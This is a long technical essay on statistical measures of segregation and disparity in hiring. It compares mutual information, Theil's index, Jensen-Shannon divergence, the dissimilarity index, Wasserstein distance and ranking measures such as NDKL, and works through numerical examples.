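Their argument from divergence treats segregation as the average distance of schools or jobs from a typical make-up, for which the natural choice is the make-up of everyone pooled together. For some measures of distance, however, a different reference would be closer to the schools or jobs on average. Requiring the pooled make-up always to be the unique closest reference rules out many measures but leaves a large family, which includes squared Euclidean distance. They also require that blurring the data, for example by merging two groups, never increase the distance between two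 distributions. With three or more categories, only the Kullback-Leibler divergence meets both requirements, apart from a choice of units.

This reasoning applies when the pooled make-up is the right comparison. Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte note that the condition on the reference may not matter if an analyst measures segregation against a theoretical or normative distribution. Hiring disputes often involve a standard of this kind, such as the qualified workforce in *Wards Cove*. An average Kullback-Leibler divergence from that workforce is a usable measure, but it is not mutual information.

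One requirement is enough to justify the entropy formula. The diversity of detailed groups must equal the diversity of the broad groups that contain them plus the average diversity within those broad groups. Entropy is the only continuous measure of diversity with this property, apart from a choice of units.

For the comparison with independence, they interpret a theorem by the mathematician James Fullwood. Four of its six conditions are that the measure changes smoothly, ignores labels, is symmetric, and is zero when there is only one group or one location. The fifth is that when separate islands each have their own groups and locations, total segregation equals the segregation between the islands plus the population-weighted average within them. The sixth is more technical, but it implies that if only people's broad group affects where they end up, recording their detailed group must leave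 the measure unchanged.

### Merging jobs and merging groups

These conditions are mostly about merging categories, which analysts of hiring data often have to do because personnel records may contain hundreds of job titles and applicants may describe their ethnicity in many ways. Merging categories never increases mutual information, and the chain rule gives the exact size of any decrease.

Suppose the 50 engineers in the example are 25 software engineers, all from A, and 25 hardware engineers, 15 from A and 10 from B. Among engineers alone, the mutual information between group and specialty is 0.236 bits. Engineers are half of all hires, so recording the specialty adds 0.118 bits and raises the total from 0.278 to 0.396. If each specialty had instead employed 20 people from A and 5 from B, recording it would have added nothing. Merging all the jobs into the single category "hired" reduces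 the mutual information to zero.

An employer that uses more job titles can have higher mutual information than another whose hiring is just as segregated, so a fair comparison needs job titles at the same level of detail for both. Very fine titles also leave few people in each combination of group and job, which allows chance to raise the measured mutual information.

Merging groups works the same way. One employer in the earlier discussion of subgroups hired 60% of white men and Black women but 40% of Black men and white women. With all four subgroups separate, the mutual information between selection and group is 0.029 bits. It falls to zero when the subgroups are merged into men and women, or into Black and white applicants.

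Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte measure such losses in the 2021 census of England and Wales, which records 19 ethnic groups within five broad ones. For areas of about 300 people, the five broad groups preserve 58% of the mutual information between ethnicity and place. In the London borough of Croydon they preserve only 52%. Much of the loss there comes from combining all white residents into one group, because white British people live mainly in the south of the borough and other white people in the north. If the analyst can keep only two groups, dividing Croydon's residents into white British and everyone else preserves 37% of the information, compared with 30% for white and non-white. In 21 other London boroughs, the white and non-white division preserves more. The best choice of categories therefore depends partly on the data, and an employer's usual reporting categories may not be the ones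 that best capture how groups differ across its jobs.

Merging locations gives a similar breakdown. Frankel and Volij found that segregation between school districts in the same city made up 33% of school segregation in the United States. A company with several sites could use the same calculation to separate differences between sites from differences between jobs at each site.

### Theil's index and other normalisations

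Because the maximum depends on the table, many researchers divide mutual information by one of its upper bounds. Theil's information theory index divides it by the entropy of the groups:

Theil's index = I(G; J) / H(G)

Theil's index, I(G; J) / H(G), is the share of the uncertainty about group that knowing the job removes. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo add a counterpart, I(G; J) / H(J), the share of the uncertainty about the job that knowing the group removes. Both are 0.278 for the hires in the original example, because H(G) and H(J) are both 1 bit. In Kujundzic and Pieters's labour market, however, Theil's index is 0.14 and its counterpart is 0.21. Dividing by either entropy makes the measure asymmetric, so anyone who reports a "normalised mutual information" should state the divisor.

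Normalisation also changes rankings. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo, drawing on Frankel and Volij, compare three cities in which no school mixes groups. The first has three groups of 50 pupils, each in its own school. The second has two groups of 50, each in its own school. The third has 99 pupils of one group in one school and one pupil of another group in a second school. Theil's index, which is normalised, is 1 for all three because separation is complete. Mutual information is 1.58 bits, 1 bit and 0.08 bits, respectively.

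An employer with 99 engineers from A and one receptionist from B would resemble the last city. The value of 1 correctly shows that jobs and groups coincide, but a reader could easily take it for evidence of severe stratification when it rests on one person. The value of 0.08 is low because knowing someone's group can add little information about their job, since a guess of "engineer" is already right 99 times in 100. The low value doesn't mean the employer placed the receptionist fairly.

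Mutual information and Theil's index can move in opposite directions. In US public schools between 1989 and 2005, Mora and Ruiz-Castillo found that mutual information between ethnic group and school rose from 0.63 to 0.71 bits, while Theil's index fell from 0.43 to 0.41. Theil's index divides mutual information by the entropy of the groups, which grew proportionally faster than mutual information as minority pupils rose from 35% to 48% of the total. About 37% of the rise in mutual information came from greater separation between white and minority pupils. The rest came from separation among the minority groups, which had weakened but now applied to many more pupils. Changes in group shares can therefore affect either measure even without a change in how schools or employers assign people.

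Mora and Ruiz-Castillo argue that Theil's index is also harder to break down by group. In one of their examples, with three groups and two schools, the usual formula attributes 3.45 points of the index, on a scale of 100, to the separation of white from Asian pupils. But when they change the data so that white and Asian pupils attend the two schools in the same proportions, the index falls by 7.14 points. Their change also replaces ten white pupils with ten Asian ones, which raises the divisor. With the group totals fixed, the index would have fallen by the expected 3.45 points. The objection is therefore serious for comparisons between years or employers with different group shares. It doesn't apply within a single table, because dividing every part by the same number leaves the percentages unchanged, as they acknowledge.

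Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte doubt that dividing by the maximum is informative, because real populations rarely come close to that extreme. They would prefer a baseline that models how people would be distributed without segregation.

### Relative diversity or segregation?

Roberto (2016), in *The Divergence Index*, raises the more basic objection that Theil's index measures relative diversity, not segregation. Entropy doesn't depend on which group is larger. In Roberto's example, women are 75% of the students at a university but 25% of those in an engineering course. The course and the university have the same entropy, so if segregation is the extent to which a course is less diverse than the university, this course scores zero, even though women are heavily under-represented in it. The course's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the university is 0.79 bits.

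Roberto therefore proposes a divergence index, which averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each place's population mix from that of the whole region. Counting only Black and white residents, the Detroit metropolitan area is 75% white, while the city is 9% white and the suburbs are 88% white. Differences between city and suburbs account for 63% of the area's segregation under both the divergence index and Theil's index. The city contributes 50% of the total and the suburbs 14% on the divergence index, but the city contributes 13% and the suburbs 50% on Theil's.

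Kujundzic and Pieters's two occupations show the same reversal:

| Occupation | Share of workers | Women | Contribution by divergence | Contribution by fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 85% | 75% | 16% | 71% |
| Smaller | 15% | 18% | 84% | 29% |

Both columns of contributions add up to the same 0.131 bits. Men make up 82% of workers in the smaller occupation but only 34% of the workforce, so the occupation's make-up is far from the workforce's. But its entropy is only moderately lower, because entropy depends on how evenly workers are split between the groups, not on which group is the majority.

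Most of the reply to Roberto also follows from the table. The average fall in entropy and the average divergence are two of the three formulas for mutual information, so they always give the same total when each person belongs to exactly one place or job. Roberto also states that Theil's index is the divergence index divided by the overall entropy. The overall divergence index is therefore the same quantity as mutual information, and Theil's index can be zero only when every job has the same make-up as the workforce. A university with an engineering course like Roberto's would have a positive overall score.

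The objection holds for the scores given to individual places. Across the 100 largest US cities, Roberto found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between the two indices for whole cities, depending on the groups included, but average correlations of only 0.10 to 0.39 for neighbourhoods within them. An analyst who wants a normalised figure for each job can divide its Kullback-Leibler divergence, instead of its fall in entropy, by the entropy of the groups. The weighted average of these figures is still Theil's index, and a job scores zero only if its make-up matches that of the workforce.

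Roberto also points out that the identity can fail if places overlap, as when each resident's neighbourhood includes the people next door. The average entropy of the places can then exceed that of the region, which makes Theil's index negative. This problem does not arise in a table of hires that puts each person in only one job.

### A penalty for training classifiers

Computer scientists later began training models to reduce mutual information, as well as using it to describe outcomes. In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012), Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues added a penalty to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The penalty was an estimate of the mutual information between group and the model's prediction. Users could raise the penalty's weight to make predictions depend less on group, at the expense of accuracy.

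Mutual information is hard to estimate for more complicated models, so later researchers used substitutes. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), Brian Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell trained a second model to guess the group from the first model's prediction, and trained the first to make guessing difficult. The lowest average surprise any guesser can achieve is H(G) minus the mutual information. If the second model does no better than guessing from the overall group shares, that suggests little information remains, though a poor guesser may have missed it. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018), Daniel Moyer and colleagues penalised an upper bound on the mutual information instead of using a second model.

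All of these penalties depend on the output the designer chooses. If the output is only "hire" or "reject", the penalty for the employer of A and B is already zero, and training would not reduce the 0.278 bits of mutual information between group and job.

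## Distances between the groups' job distributions

Mutual information compares each group's job distribution with that of all hires. To compare two groups directly, an analyst might use the Kullback-Leibler divergence of one from the other. Group A's hires split 80–20 between engineering and support work and group B's split 20–80, so the divergence of A from B is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits.

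This divergence can be infinite. Suppose an employer hires 50 engineers from group A, and 49 engineers and one receptionist from group B. The divergence of A from B is 0.029 bits, but the divergence of B from A is infinite because A has no receptionists. Small employers and rare job titles often leave cells empty. Some analysts add a small number to every cell, but then the result depends on the number they add. Adding half a person to each cell makes the divergence of B from A 0.019 bits, while adding a hundredth of a person makes it 0.106 bits.

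### Jensen-Shannon divergence

In 1991 Jianhua Lin proposed a divergence that compares both distributions with their average instead of with each other. Let P and Q be the two groups' job distributions. The calculation begins with their mixture, which gives each job the average of its two shares:

M(j) = ½ P(j) + ½ Q(j)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of P and Q from this mixture:

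JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

For A and B, the mixture is the overall job distribution, half engineers and half support staff. Each group's divergence from it is 0.278 bits, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is also 0.278 bits.

The result is always finite, because the mixture includes every job that either group holds. A job's share in M is at least half its share in P, so the ratio P(j)/M(j) is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. The divergence between two groups therefore ranges from 0 bits, when their job distributions are identical, to 1 bit, when they have no job in common. It stays the same if P and Q are swapped. For the employer with one receptionist, it is 0.01 bits.

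### The weighted version and mutual information

Lin also defined a version for any number of distributions with any weights. If the weights are the groups' shares of all hires, the result is exactly the mutual information between group and job. The mixture is then the overall job distribution, because

M(j) = Σ P(g) × P(j | g) = P(j)

where the sum runs over groups. The weighted average of the groups' divergences from the mixture is therefore their average divergence from the overall job distribution, which is one of the three formulas for mutual information.

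With equal weights, the two quantities agree only if the groups are the same size, as A and B are. Suppose 90 of the 100 hires came from A and 10 from B, with the same 80–20 and 20–80 splits. The equally weighted divergence would still be 0.278 bits, but the mutual information would fall to 0.105 bits, because most hires would belong to A and you could infer less about a typical hire's job from their group. The equally weighted divergence is the mutual information for a hypothetical workforce with groups of equal size. It is suitable for comparing how two groups fare, while the version weighted by group size is suitable for describing the whole workforce.

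With three or more groups, some analysts calculate a divergence for every pair and average the results. That average differs from the mutual information, even when the groups are equally large. If three such groups each work in a different job, every pair has a divergence of 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit, but the mutual information is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If instead a group C of the same size is added to A and B, and its hires split evenly between the two jobs, the divergence is 0.278 bits between A and B and 0.073 for each of the other pairs. The average is then 0.141 bits and the mutual information is 0.185. The mutual information is 1.585 times the average in the first example and 1.31 times the average in the second, so no constant factor converts one into the other.

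Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte cite a warning from Reardon and Firebaugh, two sociologists who compared multigroup indices, that averaging two-group indices can make an index meaningless. The pairwise figures are still useful because they show which groups differ most.

### The square root, and the choice of logarithm

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense because it can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to B by way of C can't be shorter than going directly. For groups A, B and C, the divergences from A to C and from C to B add up to 0.146 bits, while the divergence from A to B is 0.278 bits.

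Taking the square root of the divergence solves this. The direct distance is then 0.527, and the two legs are 0.270 each, or 0.541 together. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, proved that this square root, known as the Jensen-Shannon distance, always obeys the triangle inequality. Okamura (2025), in *Metrization of Powers of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence*, proved that no power above one half always does. The proof uses distributions like those of A, B and C but much closer together. For small gaps, doubling the gap roughly quadruples the divergence, so the direct divergence is about twice the sum of the two legs. The square root only roughly doubles, so the direct distance is about equal to that of the two legs combined.

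The distance is useful for clustering many groups or employers by similarity, because it satisfies the triangle inequality, which some clustering and search algorithms rely on. For comparing a single pair of groups, its only advantage is that the number is larger. Both versions put pairs in the same order.

The logarithm also affects the number. Natural logarithms give a divergence in nats, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats. There is a further variation in Sason (2014), *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures*, where the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler terms instead of their average. The same two tables of hires can therefore produce any of these values:

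| Convention | A and B | Complete separation |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, bits | 0.278 | 1 |
| Divergence, natural logarithms | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| Distance, base 2 | 0.527 | 1 |
| Distance, natural logarithms | 0.439 | 0.833 |
| Sum of the two terms, natural logarithms | 0.385 | 1.386 |

A published value of 0.83 might therefore mean that two groups have no job in common, or that they differ a great deal but still share some jobs. A value of 0.53 could be the distance for splits of 80–20 and 20–80, or the divergence in bits for splits of 90–10 and 10–90. Software packages also return different quantities. The function in dit's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, from a Python package for information theory, returns the divergence in bits, whereas the Java code in Smile's *Class JensenShannonDistance* returns the square root of the divergence. Anyone who publishes a value should state the base of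 the logarithm, the weights, and whether the value is the divergence or its square root.

### The dissimilarity index

Economists and sociologists more often use a simpler measure, the dissimilarity index. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two groups' job shares:

D = ½ Σ |P(j) − Q(j)|

For A and B, the shares differ by 0.6 in both jobs, so D = ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. D is 0 when the job distributions are identical and 1 when the groups share no job. Mathematicians call it the total variation distance, and it satisfies the triangle inequality without taking its square root.

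*Methodological analysis of segregation indexes* (Duncan and Duncan, 1955) established the index as the standard measure of residential segregation. According to the encyclopedia article *Segregation Indices*, the paper showed that the rival indices of the time contained little information that this one did not already capture. The index remained the standard until 1976, when a critique by Cortese and colleagues reopened a debate that has continued since. Kujundzic and Pieters report that the index is still the most widely used measure of occupational segregation in economics.

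It is easy to interpret as the share of one group who would have to change jobs for the two distributions to match. Group A has 40 engineers and 10 support staff. If 30 of the engineers, or 60% of A's 50 hires, moved to support work, A's split would be 20–80, the same as B's.

This reading allows the number of people in each job to change. After those 30 moves, the employer would have 20 engineers instead of 50. If the number of posts in each job is fixed, 15 engineers from A would have to trade places with 15 support staff from B, so 30% of the 100 hires would move. In general, when the posts are fixed, the share of all hires who must move is 2 × P(A) × P(B) × D, which is never more than half of D.

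For two groups, D also equals the share of one group working in jobs where that group is over-represented, minus the share of the other group working in those same jobs. Leoncini, Macaluso and Polselli (2023), in *Gender Segregation*, studied UK employees from 2005 to 2020 and found that 69% of women and 35% of men worked in sectors that employed a larger share of women than of men. D across sectors was therefore about 0.34, so roughly a third of either women or men would have had to change sector for the distributions to match.

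Hiring more people from one group in the same proportions across jobs does not change D, but changing the sizes of the jobs can. Kujundzic and Pieters's invented labour market grows from 70 women and 100 men in one year to 375 women and 190 men in a later year. They built the later table by multiplying whole rows and columns of the earlier one, so the odds ratio between sex and occupation stays at 0.07, but D falls from 0.56 to 0.33. They conclude that D does not distinguish a change in the structure of the economy from a change in segregation. That conclusion depends on accepting the odds ratio as the standard, since the two sexes' job distributions did become more alike and D measures this correctly.

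### How D limits the Jensen-Shannon divergence

If the Jensen-Shannon divergence is in bits and weights the two groups equally, the dissimilarity index confines it to a range:

1 − h((1 − D) / 2) ≤ JSD ≤ D

Here h(x) is the entropy of a two-way split with shares x and 1 − x. For D = 0.6, the lower limit is 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 and the upper limit is 0.6. A and B are exactly at the lower limit.

The reason is easiest to see job by job. Define the imbalance of a job as

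t(j) = |P(j) − Q(j)| / (P(j) + Q(j))

It is 0 if equal shares of the two groups hold the job and 1 if only one group holds it. Averaged over jobs with the weights M(j), the imbalance is D. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is an average with the same weights, but of a different quantity:

JSD = Σ M(j) × [1 − h((1 − t(j)) / 2)]

The expression in brackets is the number of bits of information that a person's job gives about their group, if the groups are equally large. It rises from 0 to 1 as the imbalance does, along a curve that starts flat and steepens. The curve is never above the straight line from 0 to 1, so the divergence cannot exceed D. Because the curve steepens, its average is at least its value at the average imbalance, which gives the lower limit.

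The divergence is therefore lowest for a given D when every job is equally imbalanced, as in the A and B example, where both jobs have an imbalance of 0.6. The divergence is highest when each job is either completely segregated or perfectly balanced. Suppose 60% of A's hires were engineers, 60% of B's were support staff, and the remaining 40% of each group were drivers. D would still be 0.6, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be 0.6 bits, more than twice as high as in the A and B example. Sason proved by a different method that the lower limit can't be raised.

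The range is widest in relative terms when differences are small. For D = 0.2, the divergence can be anywhere from 0.029 to 0.2 bits. The measures differ in how they treat severe imbalance in a few jobs. Leoncini and colleagues note that their version of the index does not change when workers move between sectors that the same sex dominates. If women moved from a job where they were slightly over-represented to one where they were heavily over-represented, D would stay the same, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence would rise.

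### Better and worse jobs

None of these measures takes account of which jobs are better, so a move from the best-paid job to the worst counts the same as a move between two jobs with equal pay, provided the shares are the same. Consider two employers who each hire 100 people from group A and 100 from group B into four jobs:

| Annual pay | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
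| Group A, both employers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Group B, first employer | 35 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Group B, second employer | 25 | 25 | 35 | 15 |

At both employers, ten members of B are one step lower than they would be if B had the same distribution as A. Both employers have a dissimilarity index of 0.1 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.015 bits. But the step costs each of the ten people $10,000 a year at the first employer and $60,000 at the second.

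The Wasserstein distance captures this by placing the jobs on a numerical scale, such as pay, and measuring how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. As *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) explains, pairing values at the same percentile matches two distributions on a single scale with the least movement. The analyst therefore pairs hires from the two groups who are at the same percentile of pay and averages the absolute gaps between them. (Other versions average the squared gaps and take the square root, or use only the largest gap.) The distance is $1,000 per hire at the first employer and $6,000 at the second.

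Suppose support staff earn $50,000 and engineers earn $100,000 in the original A and B. The lowest-paid fifth of each group are support staff and the highest-paid fifth are engineers. In the middle 60%, A's hires are engineers and B's are support staff, who earn $50,000 less, so the distance is 0.6 × $50,000 = $30,000.

The choice of scale can change the result. Suppose the four jobs are grades 1 to 4 and the analyst measures distance in grades instead of pay. Ten people in a hundred are then one grade lower at each employer, so the distance is 0.1 grades for both and the difference between the employers disappears. Grades make sense if pay data are missing or if rank itself matters, but using them means assuming that every step is equally large.

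The Wasserstein distance also doesn't show which group is better paid. If engineers were the worse-paid staff, the distance between A and B would still be $30,000, but B would be the better-paid group. The distance equals the difference in average pay when one group earns less than or the same as the other at every percentile, and is larger otherwise. If everyone in one group earns $60,000, while half of the other group earn $50,000 and half earn $70,000, the distance is $10,000 although the averages are equal. An analyst should therefore report each group's average pay alongside the distance.

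With only two categories, the Wasserstein distance gives no more information than the dissimilarity index. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) describes a system that rewrites job descriptions to attract more diverse candidates and is rewarded for bringing the sex ratio of the matched candidates close to a target. The reward uses a Wasserstein distance that ranges from 0 to 1. If men and women are coded as 0 and 1, this distance is the difference between the actual and target shares of women, which is also the dissimilarity index.

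The distance is more useful for software that gives applicants a score. An employer can choose any score as the cutoff, and equal selection rates at one cutoff do not guarantee equal rates at another. Strong demographic parity requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every group. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) lists three measures of departure from it: the Wasserstein distance, total variation and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. For scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance is the gap in selection rates averaged over all cutoffs, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap at any cutoff. *Sublinear Algorithms for Wasserstein and Total Variation Distances* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance to audit models trained on US income data, with about 417,000 records split almost evenly between men and women.

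Some researchers apply the Kullback-Leibler divergence to scores instead, as in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026), which compares the predicted scores of male and female candidates. The divergence does not account for how far apart the scores are. If all the men score 0.50, the divergence is infinite whether all the women score 0.51 or 0.99, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

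### Ranked lists of candidates

Recruiters often see a ranked list before anyone has hired or rejected a candidate, and they are more likely to notice the people near the top. In 2017 Ke Yang and Julia Stoyanovich adapted the Kullback-Leibler divergence to such lists, comparing the make-up of the top places with that of the whole population at several cutoffs. Two years later LinkedIn researchers used a similar measure on a product with a very large number of users. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, began with a simpler quantity, the skew of a group in the top k places:

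skew = ln(group's share of the top k / group's target share)

In the paper's example, 40% of the qualified candidates are men, but only 20 of the top 100 results are. The skew for men is ln(0.5), or −0.69. (The paper gives −0.3, which is the value with base-10 logarithms.) A skew of zero means the group has its target share.

Skew describes one group at one cutoff. To summarise a whole list, Geyik and colleagues calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the groups' shares of the top i places from their target shares, for every i from 1 to the end of the list. They then average these divergences, weighting the i-th by 1/log₂(i + 1) so that the top places count most. They call the result normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL). Because the target is the second argument, the divergence stays finite when a group is missing from the top places. It becomes infinite only if they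 include a candidate from a group with a target of zero.

For a list of two men followed by two women, with a target of half each, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.693, for the first place and for the first two, 0.057 for the first three and zero for all four. With weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43, NDKL is 0.45. Two women followed by two men would give the same value, and Geyik and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not show which group is at a disadvantage. NDKL also can't reach zero here, because the first place taken alone is always all men or all women. Even a list that alternates between men and women scores 0.28. Short lists therefore look unequal on this measure whatever their order, and comparing lists of different lengths can mislead. Researchers still use NDKL. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari,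 2026) gives more weight to simulated rankings that score well on it or on Yang and Stoyanovich's version.

In 2018, LinkedIn tested a re-ranking algorithm for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of users of its recruiter search tool. A random half saw candidates in order of the existing model's scores. For the other half, the algorithm filled each place with the highest-scoring candidate available, unless one sex was about to fall below its target share, in which case the place went to a candidate of that sex. Results were representative in 33% of searches with the old ranking and 95% with the new one. The average skew of the more under-represented sex in the top 100 was −0.259 with the old ranking (about 77% of its target share) and −0.011 with the new one. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates accepted changed significantly, and LinkedIn then introduced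 the new ranking for all users.

The target in this test was the sex ratio among candidates who met the recruiter's search criteria. If a recruiter's criteria excluded most of the women who could do a job, a list with very few women would still have counted as representative.

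## When the measures agree and when they rank outcomes differently

An employer may want to know whether its hiring outcomes differ less by group than they did last year, or which of two screening programs produces larger differences between groups. Both questions involve comparing two tables of hiring outcomes by group. For some pairs of tables, all the usual measures give the same answer and differ only in the size of the numbers, but for others the answer depends on which measure is used.

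### One free number

The simplest case of agreement has two groups, two outcomes and fixed marginals. If 100 people from A and 100 from B apply for 100 places, the number of places that go to B determines the rest of the table, because A gets the remaining places and the employer rejects everyone else. More generally, let q be the overall selection rate, p_A and p_B the groups' shares of the applicants, and d the amount by which A's selection rate exceeds B's. Then:

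q_A = q + p_B × d

q_B = q − p_A × d

As d grows, A's rate rises and B's falls, so the rate difference, the shortfall and mutual information rise, while the impact ratio and the odds ratio fall further below 1. If an employer tries several screening programs on the same applicants, with the same number of places each time, and all the programs favor the same group, each of these measures will rank the programs in the same order.

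The measures rank the outcomes in the same order but give different ratios between them. Moving from selection rates of 55% and 45% to 60% and 40% doubles the rate difference, from 10 to 20 percentage points, but quadruples mutual information, from 0.007 to 0.029 bits.

### Reshuffling jobs without regard to group

A more general condition for agreement covers any number of groups and jobs. In the earlier example, 60% of A's hires are engineers, 60% of B's are support staff, and the remaining 40% of each group are drivers. If the employer abolishes the driving jobs and tosses a coin to decide whether each driver becomes an engineer or joins the support staff, A's hires will on average split 80–20 between engineering and support, and B's 20–80, as in the original A and B example. The coin tosses don't depend on group, so they can't add stratification. Here they reduce it, because all the support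 staff used to come from B and now a fifth of them come from A.

In symbols, let π(j, k) be the probability that someone in job j moves to job k. Each group's new job distribution is

P′(k | g) = Σ P(j | g) × π(j, k)

where the sum runs over the old jobs j. The essential condition is that π does not depend on g. Lasso de la Vega and Volij treat an allocation as at least as segregated as any other that such a reshuffle can produce from it. They adapted this ordering from the statistician David Blackwell, who used it in the early 1950s to compare experiments by how informative they are. In their version, a person's location, or here their job, is the result of the experiment, and their group is the unknown fact.

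An index has the data processing property if a reshuffle of this kind can never raise it. Mutual information, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the dissimilarity index D all have this property. D has it because each job has a surplus of one group's share over the other's, and a reshuffle only divides these surpluses among the new jobs. Surpluses of A and B that end up in the same new job cancel, and no new surplus can arise.

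All three measures therefore rank the original example as no more stratified than the version with drivers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence falls from 0.6 to 0.278 bits, but D stays at 0.6 because the drivers were evenly balanced and moving them does not cancel anything.

Lasso de la Vega and Volij proved that a ranking never contradicts Blackwell's if and only if it satisfies four axioms. Two are the conditions on splitting a location described earlier. The other two require the ranking to stay the same when locations are renamed and when a group's numbers are multiplied by the same factor everywhere. D fails one of the splitting conditions because it can stay the same when a location is split into parts with different make-ups, as in the coin example. Mutual information depends on group shares, so multiplying one group's numbers can change it. Its agreement with Blackwell's ordering therefore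 holds only between tables with the same group shares, a case Frankel and Volij had already noted. If B made up only 5% of hires in the version with drivers, mutual information would be 0.172 bits, less than the 0.278 bits in the original example with equal groups.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives two equivalent descriptions of the ordering that help explain why so many indices respect it. The more informative experiment reduces expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure of uncertainty, including entropy, and is at least as useful to every rational decision maker. For example, people who bet on a colleague's group after learning the colleague's job do no better after a group-blind reshuffle than before it, whatever the stakes.

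Several measures from the earlier sections lack the property:

- Mutual information divided by the entropy of jobs falls from 0.278 to 0.185 if the employer splits the engineers at random between two job titles. Merging the titles again, which is also group-blind, raises it.
- The Wasserstein distance on a pay scale rises if every engineer moves to a better-paid job.
- The impact ratio can show a larger disparity if selection and rejection trade places, as with the earlier rates of 96% and 84%. If the reshuffle leaves selected applicants with at least as good a chance as rejected ones, the ratio can only stay the same or move towards 1.

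Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of tables unranked. Lasso de la Vega and Volij show that, for two groups, this ordering is equivalent to an older test based on the segregation curve. To draw the curve, an analyst lists the jobs from the lowest share of B to the highest, then plots the running total of B's hires against the running total of A's, each as a share of that group's total. If one employer's curve is nowhere above another's, its hiring is at least as segregated. David James and Karl Taeuber had stated without proof that every ranking satisfying the four axioms agrees with this test. Robert Hutchens had proved it for the case where every occupation employs the same number of women.

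If the curves cross, indices can disagree even when they all have the data processing property. Suppose 60% of each group's hires are drivers, and the other 40% are engineers in group A and support staff in group B. D is 0.4 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.4 bits, compared with 0.6 and 0.278 bits in the original example. The original example is therefore more stratified by D but less stratified by the divergence. Someone who had to guess every hire's group from their job would be right 80% of the time in the original example and 70% of the time in the example with drivers. But someone who could decline to guess, and would lose heavily by being wrong, would prefer the example with drivers, because the job identifies the group with certainty for 40% of hires.

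### Groups of unequal size

If an employer selects 50% of applicants from group A and 25% from group B, the impact ratio is 0.5 and the rate difference is 25 percentage points, whatever the sizes of the groups. Mutual information does depend on group size. It is 0.049 bits when the groups are equally large but 0.009 bits when B makes up 5% of applicants.

When B is small, the overall selection rate is close to A's, so B's divergence from the whole is 0.171 bits, up from 0.051 when the groups are equal in size. But B's divergence then has a weight of only 5% in the average, instead of 50%, and A's divergence is nearly zero.

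This can make the impact ratio and mutual information rank two employers in opposite orders. With equally large groups, selection rates of 50% and 38% give an impact ratio of 0.76 and mutual information of 0.011 bits. By mutual information, this employer's hiring differs more by group than that of the employer who selects members of a 5% minority at half the majority's rate, even though the second employer's impact ratio is lower, at 0.5.

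### Rare selection

If the groups are again equal in size, selection rates of 2% and 1% give an impact ratio of 0.5, just as rates of 50% and 25% do, but mutual information falls to 0.0012 bits. Rates of 50% and 45% easily pass the four-fifths rule, yet they give higher mutual information, 0.0018 bits.

In both cases with a ratio of 0.5, two thirds of the people selected come from A, so learning that someone was selected gives the same 0.082 bits of information about their group. But when the employer selects only 1.5% of applicants, almost everyone is rejected, and the rejected applicants are split almost evenly between the groups. For rare selection, mutual information is therefore roughly the overall selection rate multiplied by the information from each selection, or 0.015 × 0.082 = 0.0012 bits.

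Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, the work whose definition Watkins and colleagues criticised, found a similar effect with a different measure of predictability. They consider someone who guesses an applicant's group from the decision, and average the guesser's error rates for the two groups. Random guessing gives an error rate of one half. If the impact ratio is exactly 0.8 and the less selected group's rate is β, guessing that everyone selected belongs to the favored group gives

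error rate = ½ − β/8

If two groups have selection rates of 50% and 40%, predicting a person's group from the hiring decision has an error rate of 0.45. If the selection rates are 1.25% and 1%, the error rate is 0.499, which is little better than chance, although the ratio of the selection rates is 0.8 in both cases.

Feldman and colleagues suggest that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the protected group without hiring them, which would lower β. But the formula applies only if the ratio stays at 0.8. If the other group's selection rate stayed at 50% while β fell from 40% to 10%, the ratio would drop to 0.2 and the error rate to 0.3, making the disparity easier to detect.

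Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, recommends comparing selection rates by their difference rather than their ratio, partly because ratios grow very fast when favorable decisions are rare. Whether that is a fault depends on what the measure is for. A gap of one percentage point affects few applicants, but when the selection rates are 2% and 1%, it strongly affects the demographic make-up of those hired.

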